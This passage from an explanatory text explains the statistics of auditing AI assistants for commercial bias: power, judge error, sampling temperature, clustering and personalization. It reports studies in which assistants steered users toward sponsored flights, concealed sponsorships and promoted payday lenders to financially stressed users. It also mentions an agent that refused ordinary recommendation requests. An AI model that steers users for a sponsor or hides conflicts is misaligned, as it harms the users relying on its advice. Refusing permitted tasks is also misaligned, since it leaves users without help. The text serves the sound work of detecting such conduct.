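The usual test for paired answers is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the two outcomes differ. If the change being tested has no effect, those pairs should split about evenly. Maier and colleagues used the test to check whether asking for a comparison table changed how often the assistant recommended the sponsored flight. In 465 pairs only the ordinary reply recommended it, and in 6 pairs only the reply to the table request did. If the request made no difference, the probability of a split this uneven would be about 5 in 10¹²⁹.

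### Rare recommendations and small samples

The formula approximates the distribution of measured rates with a bell curve. This normal approximation works well for the sample sizes in the table, but it becomes inaccurate when an arm has few answers or when a product appears in almost none or almost all of them. If an assistant recommends a hotel in 0 of 20 answers, the estimated variance is zero and the standard confidence interval contains only 0%, even though 20 answers can't rule out a low recommendation rate. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, 95% intervals based on the approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend Wilson intervals, which still give reasonable ranges near 0% and 100%, or Bayesian ones.

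The approximation can also make an audit too small. Suppose an obscure hotel never appears in honest answers but would appear in 10% of steered ones. The formula gives 71 trials per arm. If the hotel gets no recommendations in the control arm, it needs at least six in the other arm for an exact test to reach significance. With 71 trials per arm, that happens only 73% of the time. To reach 80%, the auditor needs 78 per arm.

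### Errors in scoring

Auditors must determine whether each answer recommends the product. A text search can find a hotel's name, but telling a recommendation from a passing mention takes judgement. When there are thousands of answers, auditors often leave this to another AI model, called a judge.

Maier and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by having three models score the same 1,000 replies. GPT-4o classified 47% of the replies as recommending the sponsored flight, compared with 65% for gpt-oss-120b and 71% for GPT-4o-mini. The judges' scores mostly matched on whether a reply brought up a sponsored flight that the user hadn't asked for, but much less on whether it hid the sponsorship. gpt-oss-120b classified 5% of replies as hiding it, while the other two each classified about a third that way.

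With the table request, the rate fell to between 1% and 2% under all three judges, but the drop was about 46 points with GPT-4o and 69 with GPT-4o-mini. Maier and colleagues describe the effect as independent of the judge, which is true of the final rate but not of the size of the drop. Without human labels, we cannot tell from the three scores which judge is most accurate.

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real recommendations that it counts, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true rate and the one that the auditor sees:

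observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

The last term consists of false positives. If the judge makes the same errors in both arms, that term cancels when the auditor subtracts one arm from the other. What remains is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% the factor is 0.85, so a 5-point bias looks like one of 4.25 points. The inverse-square law then raises the number of trials:

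| Sensitivity | Specificity | Visible size of a 5-point bias | Trials per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5 points | 1,091 |
| 90% | 95% | 4.25 points | 1,587 |
| 90% | 70% | 3 points | 4,283 |
| 20% | 100% | 1 point | 6,743 |

The bottom row is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a sensitivity of roughly 20% for an AI judge that looked for faults in transaction agents' conversations.

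An auditor who knows both accuracy figures can turn the equation round to recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from 1978. It removes the distortion from the estimate but doesn't save trials, because dividing by 0.85 enlarges the chance error along with the effect. The auditor must also estimate the judge's accuracy from human-labelled answers. In one example from Lee and colleagues, where the judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, a confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 labelled answers, however many answers the judge scores.

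With too few labels, the correction can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a case in which specificity was estimated from three labels and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

Errors that differ between the arms are more dangerous because they can make an unbiased assistant look biased. Suppose the judge wrongly counts 5% of the answers that don't recommend the hotel as recommending it when ads are off, but 7% when ads are on, because it sometimes treats the ad below the answer as part of the answer. If the true recommendation rate is 20% in both arms, the assistant will seem to favour the advertiser by 1.6 points. The auditor should remove the ads before scoring and hide from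 the judge which arm each answer came from.

Software faults can distort the measured rate even more. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt at the flight experiment, the sponsored rate was 4.7% because the judge had used up its small output limit on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict, and the software recorded the empty results as "unclear". In another test, the judge read the model's private reasoning, found the word "sponsoring" and counted that as telling the user about the sponsorship. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, whereas Wu and colleagues had reported about 96%. Running thousands of extra trials would not correct such faults, but reading a few dozen raw answers and verdicts would probably reveal them.

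### What a clean result proves

An audit that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* checked whether seeing the AI judge's verdict had influenced its human labels. The check had only a 35% chance of detecting a 10-point effect (a power of 0.35), so the paper reported close agreement between the two sets of labels without claiming that the verdict had no influence.

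To show that any bias is small, the auditor needs an equivalence test. They choose a margin in advance, normally the smallest effect of interest, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the arms. If the whole interval lies within the margin, they can conclude that any bias is smaller than the margin. When the bias is actually at least as large as the margin, they will wrongly reach this conclusion at most 5% of the time. With a margin of 2 percentage points, a 20% baseline and an unbiased assistant, the auditor needs 6,852 trials per arm for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Ruling out only a shift in the advertiser's favour takes 4,947 trials per arm.

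A large audit can both find a significant bias and pass the equivalence test. With 25,580 answers per arm and rates of 20% and 20.8%, the difference is significant, but its 90% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.4 points, well within a 2-point margin.

Data from *Just Ask for a Table* show how much an equivalence test can add. Maier and colleagues varied the commission in GPT-3.5-turbo's instructions and the user's wealth, with 100 trials for each combination. The model recommended the sponsored flight to 10–15% of users with $500 and to 88–93% of those with $200,000. They concluded that the model was essentially indifferent to the commission. Averaged over the four levels of wealth, it recommended the sponsored flight in 64.25% of trials at a 1% commission and 63.25% at 20%.

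The 90% interval for that difference, calculated from the published rates, runs from −5.3 to +3.3 points. An auditor could rule out a rise of more than about 3 points, but "indifferent" is too strong a word if a 2-point rise matters. Both arms included a sponsorship, so the comparison tests the effect of the commission's size, not the effect of having a commission.

A simpler rule applies when a single answer can clearly fail, for example by hiding a commission that the assistant has a duty to disclose. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

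p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If 100 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 300 it could be about 1%. This calculation doesn't work for ordinary steering, because one recommendation of a hotel chain is not a failure in itself.

The rule also helps when checking a scorer. In another test, Maier and colleagues searched replies for company names and similar phrases to count how often assistants promoted payday lenders to users in financial trouble. They read 30 random replies and estimated that the search over-counted by less than 2%. But even if all 30 had been scored correctly, the error rate could still be almost 10%. Their main finding would still hold at that rate, since the search flagged all 200 replies from the two OpenAI models.

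The rule of three gives too low a limit on the failure rate when the judge misses failures. If the judge catches only a fifth of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15% after 100 trials with no detected failures, because the limit becomes 3 / (100 × 0.2). If nobody has measured what share of failures the judge catches, a score of zero sets no limit, as *Catching One in Five* emphasizes.

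### Two passes in *Loyal Agent Evals*

Greenwood (2026) developed the evaluation in *Loyal Agent Evals* for the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, with 40 consumer scenarios and 7 business ones. It checks whether an AI agent keeps to duties written into a contract, such as disclosing conflicts of interest and asking for confirmation before a purchase. In the published run of April 2026, the agent passed both applicable tests of loyalty in the consumer scenarios.

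In the other 38 scenarios, the software found no sign of a payment that could have influenced the agent and marked the loyalty test as not applicable. The count matches the run data from the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, in which the two requests are for a television under $1,500 and a dishwasher under $800.

After two passes, the agent's failure rate could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence, since 1 − √0.05 = 0.776. Small samples need this exact formula because the shortcut 3/n would give 150%. The agent also passed the one other applicable test, which was in the business scenarios, but counting all three passes lowers the limit only to 63%.

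An earlier version of the software gave a pass even when a scenario contained no conflict of interest. If all 40 consumer scenarios had counted as passes, the limit would have appeared to be 7%, even though this added no tests of loyalty. Greenwood found and fixed this fault before the April run, and reports the inapplicable cases.

One of the two passes may have been undeserved. In the television test, the expected behaviour included disclosing any affiliated sellers. The agent listed several televisions and, according to the AI judge, disclosed no affiliations, but the loyalty scorer passed the answer with the note "Compensation or kickback firewalled, disclosed, or refused". If that answer was a failure, one failure in two tests is consistent with a failure rate of up to 97%.

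Greenwood tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a sample contract in its instructions, and not a commercial product or one of Stanford's own prototypes. Greenwood says that the results do not certify any agent as loyal. The agent was also so cautious that it refused to recommend a restaurant or a project-management tool, so it had no chance to steer users toward one.

The agent would have to pass 59 applicable tests without a failure to lower the limit to 5%. Those tests would need to use different scenarios, because asking about the same television 59 times would mainly show how the agent handles that one request.

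## Random variation between answers to the same question

How often an auditor should repeat a question depends on how much answers to the same question vary and how much the hotel chain's recommendation rate differs between questions.

### How a model samples its words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every step it gives each token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities, as Żatuchin (2026) sets out in *The Dice Roll Method*:

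probability of a token = e^(score / T) / (sum of e^(score / T) over all tokens)

T is the temperature, which controls how much more likely high-scoring tokens are than low-scoring ones. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

Suppose an assistant has written "I would recommend the", and only three hotel chains have a realistic chance of coming next. Their scores are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5.

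| Chain | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 55% | 84% | 100% |
| B | 1.5 | 33% | 16% | 0% |
| C | 0.5 | 12% | 1% | 0% |

(At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest score.)

Many systems also use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set total. With a total of 80% and a temperature of 1, only chains A and B are kept, so chain C never appears at this point, however often the auditor asks. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a chance difference early in the answer can change the rest. A reply that opens with the old town will probably suggest different hotels from one that opens with the airport.

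Answers can differ even at temperature 0. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab: servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size changes with the load. That can alter the rounding, and if two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Żatuchin reanalysed data from Atil and colleagues, who had five models answer the same benchmark questions ten times at temperature 0. The results varied between runs for every combination of model and task.

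### Why the auditor should leave the temperature alone

A researcher who reaches a model through its programming interface can often set the temperature, and a lower one looks like a cheap way to reduce noise. But it also changes the bias that the audit measures. Suppose chain B starts to advertise and steering raises its score from 1.5 to 1.8:

| Temperature | Chain B before | Chain B after | Measured bias |
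|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 40% | 7 points |
| 0.3 | 16% | 34% | 18 points |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | none |

If steering raised the score to 2.1 instead, chain B would score higher than chain A, and its rate at temperature 0 would rise from 0% to 100%. Users receive answers at whatever temperature the company chooses, so only the bias at that temperature affects them.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of AI tests, raises a second objection to lowering the temperature, under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!" In one example, a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance of repeated answers to one question is 1/6. At temperature 0, repeated answers no longer vary, but the chance of a correct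 answer to each question is rounded to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions to 1/4. The total is 1/4 in both cases, but at temperature 0 the auditor can no longer reduce any of it by repeating questions.

Żatuchin's protocol nevertheless fixes the temperature at 0.3. That makes studies easier to compare, but Miller's advice is better for a loyalty audit. The auditor can't set the temperature in a consumer app such as ChatGPT anyway.

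### How much answers vary in AI search

Several studies from 2026 measured this variation in AI search, where an assistant looks up web pages and cites them in its answer. The marketing research firm SparkToro found that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews each returned the same list of brands less than 1% of the time when people repeated a prompt, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. *AI brand or product recommendations are extremely inconsistent* (Neerman, 2026) reports that the experiment involved 600 volunteers and nearly 3,000 prompts. How often a brand appeared varied less than its position in the list, so auditors have reason to prefer recommendation rates to average ranks.

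Requiring identical lists is a strict test, since one changed brand out of ten counts as a failure. Other researchers used Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two answers share divided by the number of distinct items across the two. Two answers that each cite four websites and have two in common score 2/6, or 0.33.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) asked three search assistants 200 questions about each of three consumer topics on nine consecutive days. The median similarity between two answers to the same question was about 0.3 for Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity.

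Asking a question once a day can't show whether the assistant itself changes from day to day or gives a different answer every time. To find out, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (*Don't Measure Once*, 2026) asked four assistants 32 questions daily for about 45 days, then asked the same questions up to ten times within 24 hours. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (*Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, 2026) asked ChatGPT 100 questions three times on each of 12 occasions over six days.

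| Items compared | Same day or occasion | Different days |
|---|---|---|
| Websites cited by ChatGPT (Mehri and colleagues) | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Sources cited by four assistants (Schulte and colleagues) | 0.32–0.43 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Brands named by four assistants (Schulte and colleagues) | 0.33–0.48 | 0.45–0.59 |

Answers from the same day differed about as much as answers from different days. The brand lists agreed less within a day than across days, presumably because the two sets of data differed in some other way. In ChatGPT's choice of websites, Mehri and colleagues attributed 66% of the variance to differences between repeated answers on the same occasion and less than 4% to the day and the occasion together. They also proved that dividing the variance this way requires at least two answers per question on each occasion. With only one, an assistant that chooses its sources separately for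 each request looks the same as one that changes them every day.

Most of these researchers have a commercial interest in the result, because repeated measurement is good for their business. Mehri and colleagues run a company that sells visibility measurements, Sielinski works for IQRush, which also sells them, and Schulte is affiliated with the company Aurora Intelligence. However, their results agree closely and are unsurprising given how sampling works. A bigger limitation for a loyalty audit is that most of the figures concern cited websites rather than recommended products.

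An auditor also has to account for variation between days. On the first day of Sielinski's study, 3.2% of Gemini's citations on bird feeders went to National Geographic, with a 95% interval of 2.4% to 4.2%, but the average over the nine days was 0.5%. The interval allowed for chance variation among that day's 200 answers, but not for whatever made the day unusual. An auditor who ran one arm that day and the other a day later could have mistaken the drop for an effect of advertising.

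Schulte and colleagues found that consistency also varied by question. Some questions produced nearly the same sources and brands every time, with similarities above 0.8, while others had similarities below 0.2.

### Variance between and within questions

Miller shows how the variation between questions and the variation within them combine. Suppose an auditor draws m questions at random from all those that travellers might ask, and asks each one K times. Every question has its own true rate, the share of answers that would recommend the chain after endless repeats. Let B be the variance of these true rates between questions, and W the average variance of single answers to the same question. The variance of the measured overall rate is then

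B/m + W/(mK)

New questions reduce both terms, but repeats reduce only W/(mK).

Take B = 0.01 and W = 0.15. They add up to 0.16, the variance of a yes-or-no answer at a baseline of 20%. A B of 0.01 means that the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the chain might appear in 10% of answers to one question and 30% of answers to another. A thousand answers can then be worth very different amounts:

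| Questions | Answers to each | B/m | W/(mK) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.00100 | 0.00015 | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00010 | 0.00015 | 1.6 points |
| 500 | 2 | 0.00002 | 0.00015 | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 1.3 points |

With ten questions, even endless repeats would leave a standard error of 3.2 points.

Whether B belongs in the calculation depends on the claim the auditor wants to make. If a regulator had prescribed those ten questions and nobody cared about any others, B/m would drop out and the standard error would be 1.2 points. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction in its report NIST AI 800-3. NIST's February 2026 announcement, *New Report*, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar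 questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that an assistant steers travellers is nearly always about the wider population of questions.

You can't work out B and W from the overall rate. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On questions about simple tables, the models' repeated answers to the same question were fairly consistent, but some questions were much harder than others. The questions about logical fallacies differed less in difficulty, but repeated answers to them varied more. Repeating questions would help more with the fallacies, and adding new questions would help more with the tables.

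An auditor can estimate W and B from a pilot with K answers per question, where K is at least two. To estimate W, the auditor calculates the variance of the answers to each question, dividing by K − 1 instead of K, and averages these variances across questions. The variance of the measured question rates overestimates B because each rate also contains chance error, so the auditor subtracts W/K. For example, if K is 10, W is 0.15 and the variance of the measured rates is 0.025, then the estimate of B is 0.025 − 0.15/10 = 0.01.

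If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, and the company reveals the model's probabilities, Miller recommends using the probability itself as the score. W then disappears, and one reading replaces endless repeats. This method doesn't work for an assistant that writes paragraphs about hotels.

### How often to repeat each question

If a new question costs no more than a repeat, one answer per question gives the most precise overall rate. But good questions often do cost more, because someone has to write them and check that travellers would really ask them. Let q be the cost of a new question and a the cost of each answer. The whole audit costs m(q + aK), and multiplying that by the variance makes m cancel:

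(B + W/K) × (q + aK) = Bq + Wa + BaK + Wq/K

For a fixed budget, the best K is the one that makes this product smallest. Only BaK and Wq/K depend on K. One grows with K while the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

K = √( (W/B) × (q/a) )

Repeats pay off when answers to one question vary a lot compared with the differences between questions, and when questions are expensive. Suppose a question costs 50 cents and an answer, with scoring, costs 5 cents. With W/B = 15 and q/a = 10, the best K is √150, or about 12. On a budget of $500 the choices compare as follows:

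| Answers per question | Questions affordable | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 909 | 1.33 points |
| 5 | 666 | 0.77 points |
| 12 | 454 | 0.70 points |
| 30 | 250 | 0.77 points |
| 100 | 90 | 1.13 points |

Any K from 5 to 30 is nearly as good as the best K. This helps the auditor, because a pilot gives only rough values of B and W.

A loyalty audit compares two arms, and this makes repeats more attractive. If the auditor pairs the answers by question, B drops out and what remains is S, the variance of the steering effect from question to question. With the same W in both arms and the usual false-alarm rate and power, Miller's formula for the number of questions becomes

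m = 7.85 × (S + 2W/K) / d²

where d is the average bias. Suppose steering adds 2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points across questions, so that S is 0.0016. Asking each question once per arm takes about 5,920 questions and 11,840 answers. Asking it ten times per arm takes about 620 questions and 12,400 answers. The auditor writes roughly a tenth as many questions and collects only 5% more answers. The best K follows from the earlier formula with S in place of B, and at the same prices it rises from 12 to about 31.

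These savings depend on S. If the company steers answers to only a few kinds of question, the effect varies widely between questions, so S is large and repeats help much less.

### Clustered standard errors and the design effect

Statisticians call a group of related trials a cluster. Ten answers to one question form a cluster, as do answers to different questions about the same city, answers collected on the same day, and answers from the same account. If an auditor treats clustered answers as independent, the standard error is usually too small.

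Clustered standard errors correct this. The auditor subtracts the overall rate from every score and adds up the results within each cluster. They then square these sums, add the squares together, take the square root and divide by the total number of answers. Suppose four questions, asked five times each, produce the hotel chain 5, 3, 0 and 0 times. The overall rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%, so each question would produce it twice on average. The four sums are 3, 1, −2 and −2, their squares add up to 18, and the standard error is √18 / 20, or 21 percentage points. The ordinary formula gives 11. (With only four clusters, even 21 is a rough figure.)

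Miller applied the method to real test results. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and its clustered error was nearly twice the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was 10% larger, so the correction can be minor even when questions share a passage.

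To plan an audit before any results exist, the auditor can use the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the number of trials needed. For clusters of equal size it is

1 + (k − 1)r

where k is the number of trials per cluster and r is the correlation between trials in the same cluster. If r is 0, clustering does no harm. If r is 1, every trial after the first is wasted, because it only repeats the result.

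For repeated questions, r equals B / (B + W), which is 0.01/0.16, or 0.0625, in the hotel example. With a hundred answers per question, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.0625, or about 7.2, so the thousand answers from ten questions are equivalent to only 139 independent ones. With two answers per question, the design effect is 1.06, and a thousand answers are equivalent to 941 independent ones.

Multiplying by the design effect also corrects sample sizes calculated for independent trials. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% takes 6,507 independent answers per arm. If the arms use different questions and the auditor asks each question ten times, the design effect is 1.56 and the number rises to about 10,170. If both arms use the same questions, the formula with S applies instead.

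A small correlation within a large cluster can greatly reduce the precision of an estimate. With r = 0.02 and 500 trials per cluster, the design effect is 11.

### How 8,387 observations shrank to about 870

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether an AI judge's verdict on one item depends on its earlier verdicts in the same conversation. Twelve models gave yes-or-no judgements on 63 items, such as computer code, forum comments and meals. They saw each item either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts that were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly mixed. Temkit ran each condition ten times and recorded the change in the share of yes or no answers as one observation. About 84,000 calls to the models produced 8,387 observations.

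Each item contributed about 133 observations, and observations of the same item had a correlation of 0.066. The design effect is therefore 1 + 132 × 0.066, or about 9.7. By Temkit's estimate, the 8,387 observations carried as much information as about 870 independent ones.

This changed one of the results. For the forum comments, a test that treated the observations as independent gave a p-value below one in ten million, but the confidence interval that allowed for clusters of items just included zero.

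Even 870 is probably too high if the conclusion is meant to cover AI models in general. Observations from the same model were also correlated, at 0.026, and each model contributed about 700. Allowing for both kinds of cluster leaves the equivalent of about 300 independent observations. The correlation within models doesn't matter if the conclusion is about these twelve models alone.

In the study, earlier verdicts shifted later ones by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty. Temkit describes this as a shift towards "no", but under the paper's own definition of its score, the published figures imply a shift towards "yes". The effect was about twice as large on items where the model wavered even with no earlier verdicts. An auditor who uses an AI judge should start a new conversation for each answer, because verdicts given in the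 same conversation form clusters.

### The Dice Roll protocol and NIST AI 800-3

Żatuchin's Dice Roll protocol, from September 2026, tries to standardize how often researchers repeat a question when they study brand recommendations. It uses a measure of reliability called the generalizability coefficient:

G = B / (B + W/K)

G is the share of the variance in the measured question averages that comes from real differences between the questions. It runs from 0, when the differences are all noise, to 1. Setting G to 0.80, a common standard, and solving for K gives K = 4W/B.

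Żatuchin applied this to the number of brands that models named in their answers, on a logarithmic scale. G was 0.96 across 250 questions, each asked five times of three models, and a single run would have been enough to reach 0.80. For five wordings of one question about Valentine's gifts, put to Gemini, G at five runs was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.52. By the rule, reaching 0.80 would then take 56 runs, but the data are also consistent with 19 runs or with no finite number.

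The gap arises because the number of brands varies widely between different questions but is nearly the same across five wordings of one question. Even a noisy measurement can distinguish the questions, but distinguishing the wordings takes far more repeats. W was almost the same in both sets of data, at about 0.08, so more erratic answers to the gift question don't explain the gap.

A loyalty auditor wants to know whether the commercial interest changes the recommendation rate, so G, which measures how well the answers show which wordings produce the chain most often, is the wrong measure. With the hotel figures, B = 0.01 and W = 0.15, a G of 0.80 would take 60 answers per question, although 12 gave the most precise overall rate at the prices above. If every question had the same rate, G would be zero, yet repeating a question would be as useful as asking a new one for estimating that rate.

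Żatuchin finds that comparing two conditions takes many more runs. In simulations with one model and one question, five runs per condition gave a 15% to 19% chance of detecting a large difference in the number of brands. Raising that chance to 80% took 15 to 25 runs.

The protocol warrants some caution. Żatuchin is chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which sells a product based on the method, and all the brand data come from Żatuchin's own earlier studies. The original version recommended fixed tiers, from 5–7 runs for exploratory work to 15–20 for rigorous work. Version 2 withdrew them because the analysis code had replaced the real data with synthetic data. Another result had relied on a field that counted the word "Research" in each answer instead of brands.

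Version 2 also corrects the brand counts. An early search for the accounting firm EY matched the letters "ey" inside other words and counted the firm in 2,912 of 3,750 answers. The corrected search found it in 437. The formula is standard statistics and doesn't depend on the faulty data. It was also tested on three datasets from other researchers, which covered political leanings and benchmark tests but not brands, and 37 of its 39 predictions of reliability came within 0.05 of the measured value.

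NIST and Żatuchin now both separate the variance between questions from the variance within them, and both favour mixed models, which are regressions that give each question its own typical level. NIST reports that these models often give narrower confidence intervals than simple averages but require more assumptions about the data. It also holds that no single formula suits every evaluation, which is more consistent with the pilot-based rule in version 2 than with the old tiers.

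NIST AI 800-3 asks evaluators to decide first which population of questions their claim covers. The Dice Roll protocol instead starts from one prompt and leaves differences in phrasing outside the scope of a single-prompt audit. A loyalty audit needs to start with the population of questions, as in NIST AI 800-3. Under the Dice Roll protocol's rule, an auditor would collect 56 answers to each of the five wordings in the Valentine's data, or 280 answers about a single gift question.

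## Personalization and memory

Because assistants adapt their answers to each user, an audit that asks every question from one account measures only the advice that one user gets. A loyalty audit therefore needs many accounts, and the auditor has to track what each account has stored.

### What makes two users' answers differ

ChatGPT can use several kinds of personal information. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists saved memories (short notes about the user), past chats, and custom instructions, in which users write what the assistant should know about them and how it should reply. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can also use stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. When a user asks for a restaurant, it may add a stored home town or diet to its search query, so two users who ask the same question can get answers based on different web pages.

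A user's location affects an assistant's answers even if the user doesn't mention it. In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had people ask their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts where to have dinner. Users said that 59% of ChatGPT's suggestions and 81% of Gemini's were local, excluding answers that named only restaurant chains.

The subscription tier affects memory as well as ads and the choice of model. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company launched a new memory system for Plus and Pro users in the United States in June 2026 and planned to extend it to the Free and Go tiers over the following weeks. In the meantime, two users with identical histories could have received different answers because only one subscribed to Plus or Pro.

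An outsider can't confirm that two accounts match. OpenAI says that the memory summary leaves out some details and that the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. Asking the assistant isn't a reliable check either. *Personalization in Practice* reports that when people had put their name in ChatGPT's custom instructions and then asked for it, ChatGPT told 39% of them that it didn't know their name.

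Accounts also change over time. ChatGPT's new system rewrites memories in the background, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July eventually becomes a note that they went. An auditor who uses the same account a month later is in effect testing a slightly different user.

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) show how to separate the effect of personalization from change over time. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, another's received a summary of a survey the person had filled in, and a third's retained nothing. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalization. Without the third group, the researchers could easily have attributed the whole change to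 memory. The study measured people's attitudes rather than the chatbot's recommendations, but an auditor can use the same kind of control by running some accounts with memory off alongside the others.

### Real users compared with stateless tests

Most tests of language models are stateless, meaning the model receives each question alone, with no information about a user. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, measured how far results from such tests differ from the answers real users see. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, the same people who took part in *Personalization in Practice*. Each person logged in, pasted 13 prompts into new chats and copied the answers into a survey.

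Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, for example of films, credit cards or companies the user might like. The other four came from benchmark tests of medical knowledge and ethics. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the programming interface. They did this first without any user information and then with three kinds of simulated user:

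- The History version put a randomly chosen conversation from WildChat, a collection of real chat logs, before the question.
- The RAG version (for retrieval-augmented generation) chose the WildChat conversations closest in meaning to the question.
- The Profile version described an invented user by joining a random description, such as a mayor who wants better public health services, to five random facts, such as "I wear glasses".

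Real users' recommendations varied more than stateless ones on all nine questions. They also varied more than those from the History and RAG versions, but tended to vary less than those from the Profile version.

The starkest example was the question about companies, where Tesla appeared in 93% of the stateless answers and 35% of real users' answers. The variance of a single yes-or-no answer, p(1 − p), is 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.065 for the stateless answers and 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.228 for real users' answers, about 3.5 times as much. To detect a 5-point rise, an auditor relying on the stateless rate would plan for 266 answers per arm but would need 1,468 from real users, even if each answer came from a different person.

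The stateless test also measures the wrong rate. Steering could add at most 7 points to Tesla's 93% in that test, but up to 65 points to its 35% among real users. An auditor who used the 93% as a baseline for answers from accounts with ads would find a large drop that advertising did not cause.

Personalization also affected answer quality. Wang and colleagues tested 514 questions from the MMLU knowledge test with ten simulated users of each kind. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, every score for a History or Profile user was lower than the lowest stateless score.

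Personalization may not explain the whole gap between 93% and 35%. The consumer apps add hidden instructions and tools that the programming interface lacks, so the answers might have differed even for a user with no history. Fresh accounts in the same apps would have been a better control. Each person also asked each question only once, so the data can't show whether 35% of users would get Tesla every time or every user would get it 35% of the time. The variance of a single answer is the same in both cases, but users would differ from each other only in the first.

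The sample also has weaknesses. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, half dropped out, often because they didn't want to log in or found the chatbot slow. When the researchers checked 50 links to the original chats, only 32 led to a chat with the right question. Of those, 27 had no problems, but four contained earlier conversation, which the instructions had forbidden. Both models are also old now.

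### Evidence from newer models

Field tests of newer models are scarce. In *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) watched 20 people build a personal website with their own ChatGPT accounts, too small a sample to estimate a recommendation rate.

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, studied brands directly, but with simulated users. They put one of ten short self-descriptions, such as that of a small-business owner in London, before questions like "best CRM software". In 2,000 runs on GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the Jaccard similarity of the recommended brands was 0.42 to 0.51 when the description stayed the same and 0.22 to 0.35 when it changed. (The two figures compare sets built from different numbers of runs, so the gap is approximate.)

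The best-known brands mostly kept their place whoever asked, while up to 75% of mid-sized brands changed. If the same is true of hotels, an auditor needs more accounts to test a mid-sized chain than a famous one. The researchers work for Unusual, a vendor with an interest in showing that brands should cater to different buyers.

AdLift's *LLM Brand Consistency Research* (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The marketing agency compared logged-in and logged-out answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in more than 1,530 pairs and reported a brand overlap of 83% to 95%, depending on the industry. That is much higher than the similarity of 0.33 to 0.59 that Schulte and colleagues found between answers to the same question, so AdLift presumably used a more lenient measure. Being logged in is also a poor indicator of how much history an account holds. The study is therefore weak evidence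 that personalization can be ignored.

### The account as the unit of observation

Suppose an auditor asks 100 questions from each of 50 accounts and collects 5,000 answers. If something in an account's history makes the hotel chain more likely to appear in one answer, it probably has the same effect on the next. With a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same account, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 5,000 answers give about as much information as 840 independent ones.

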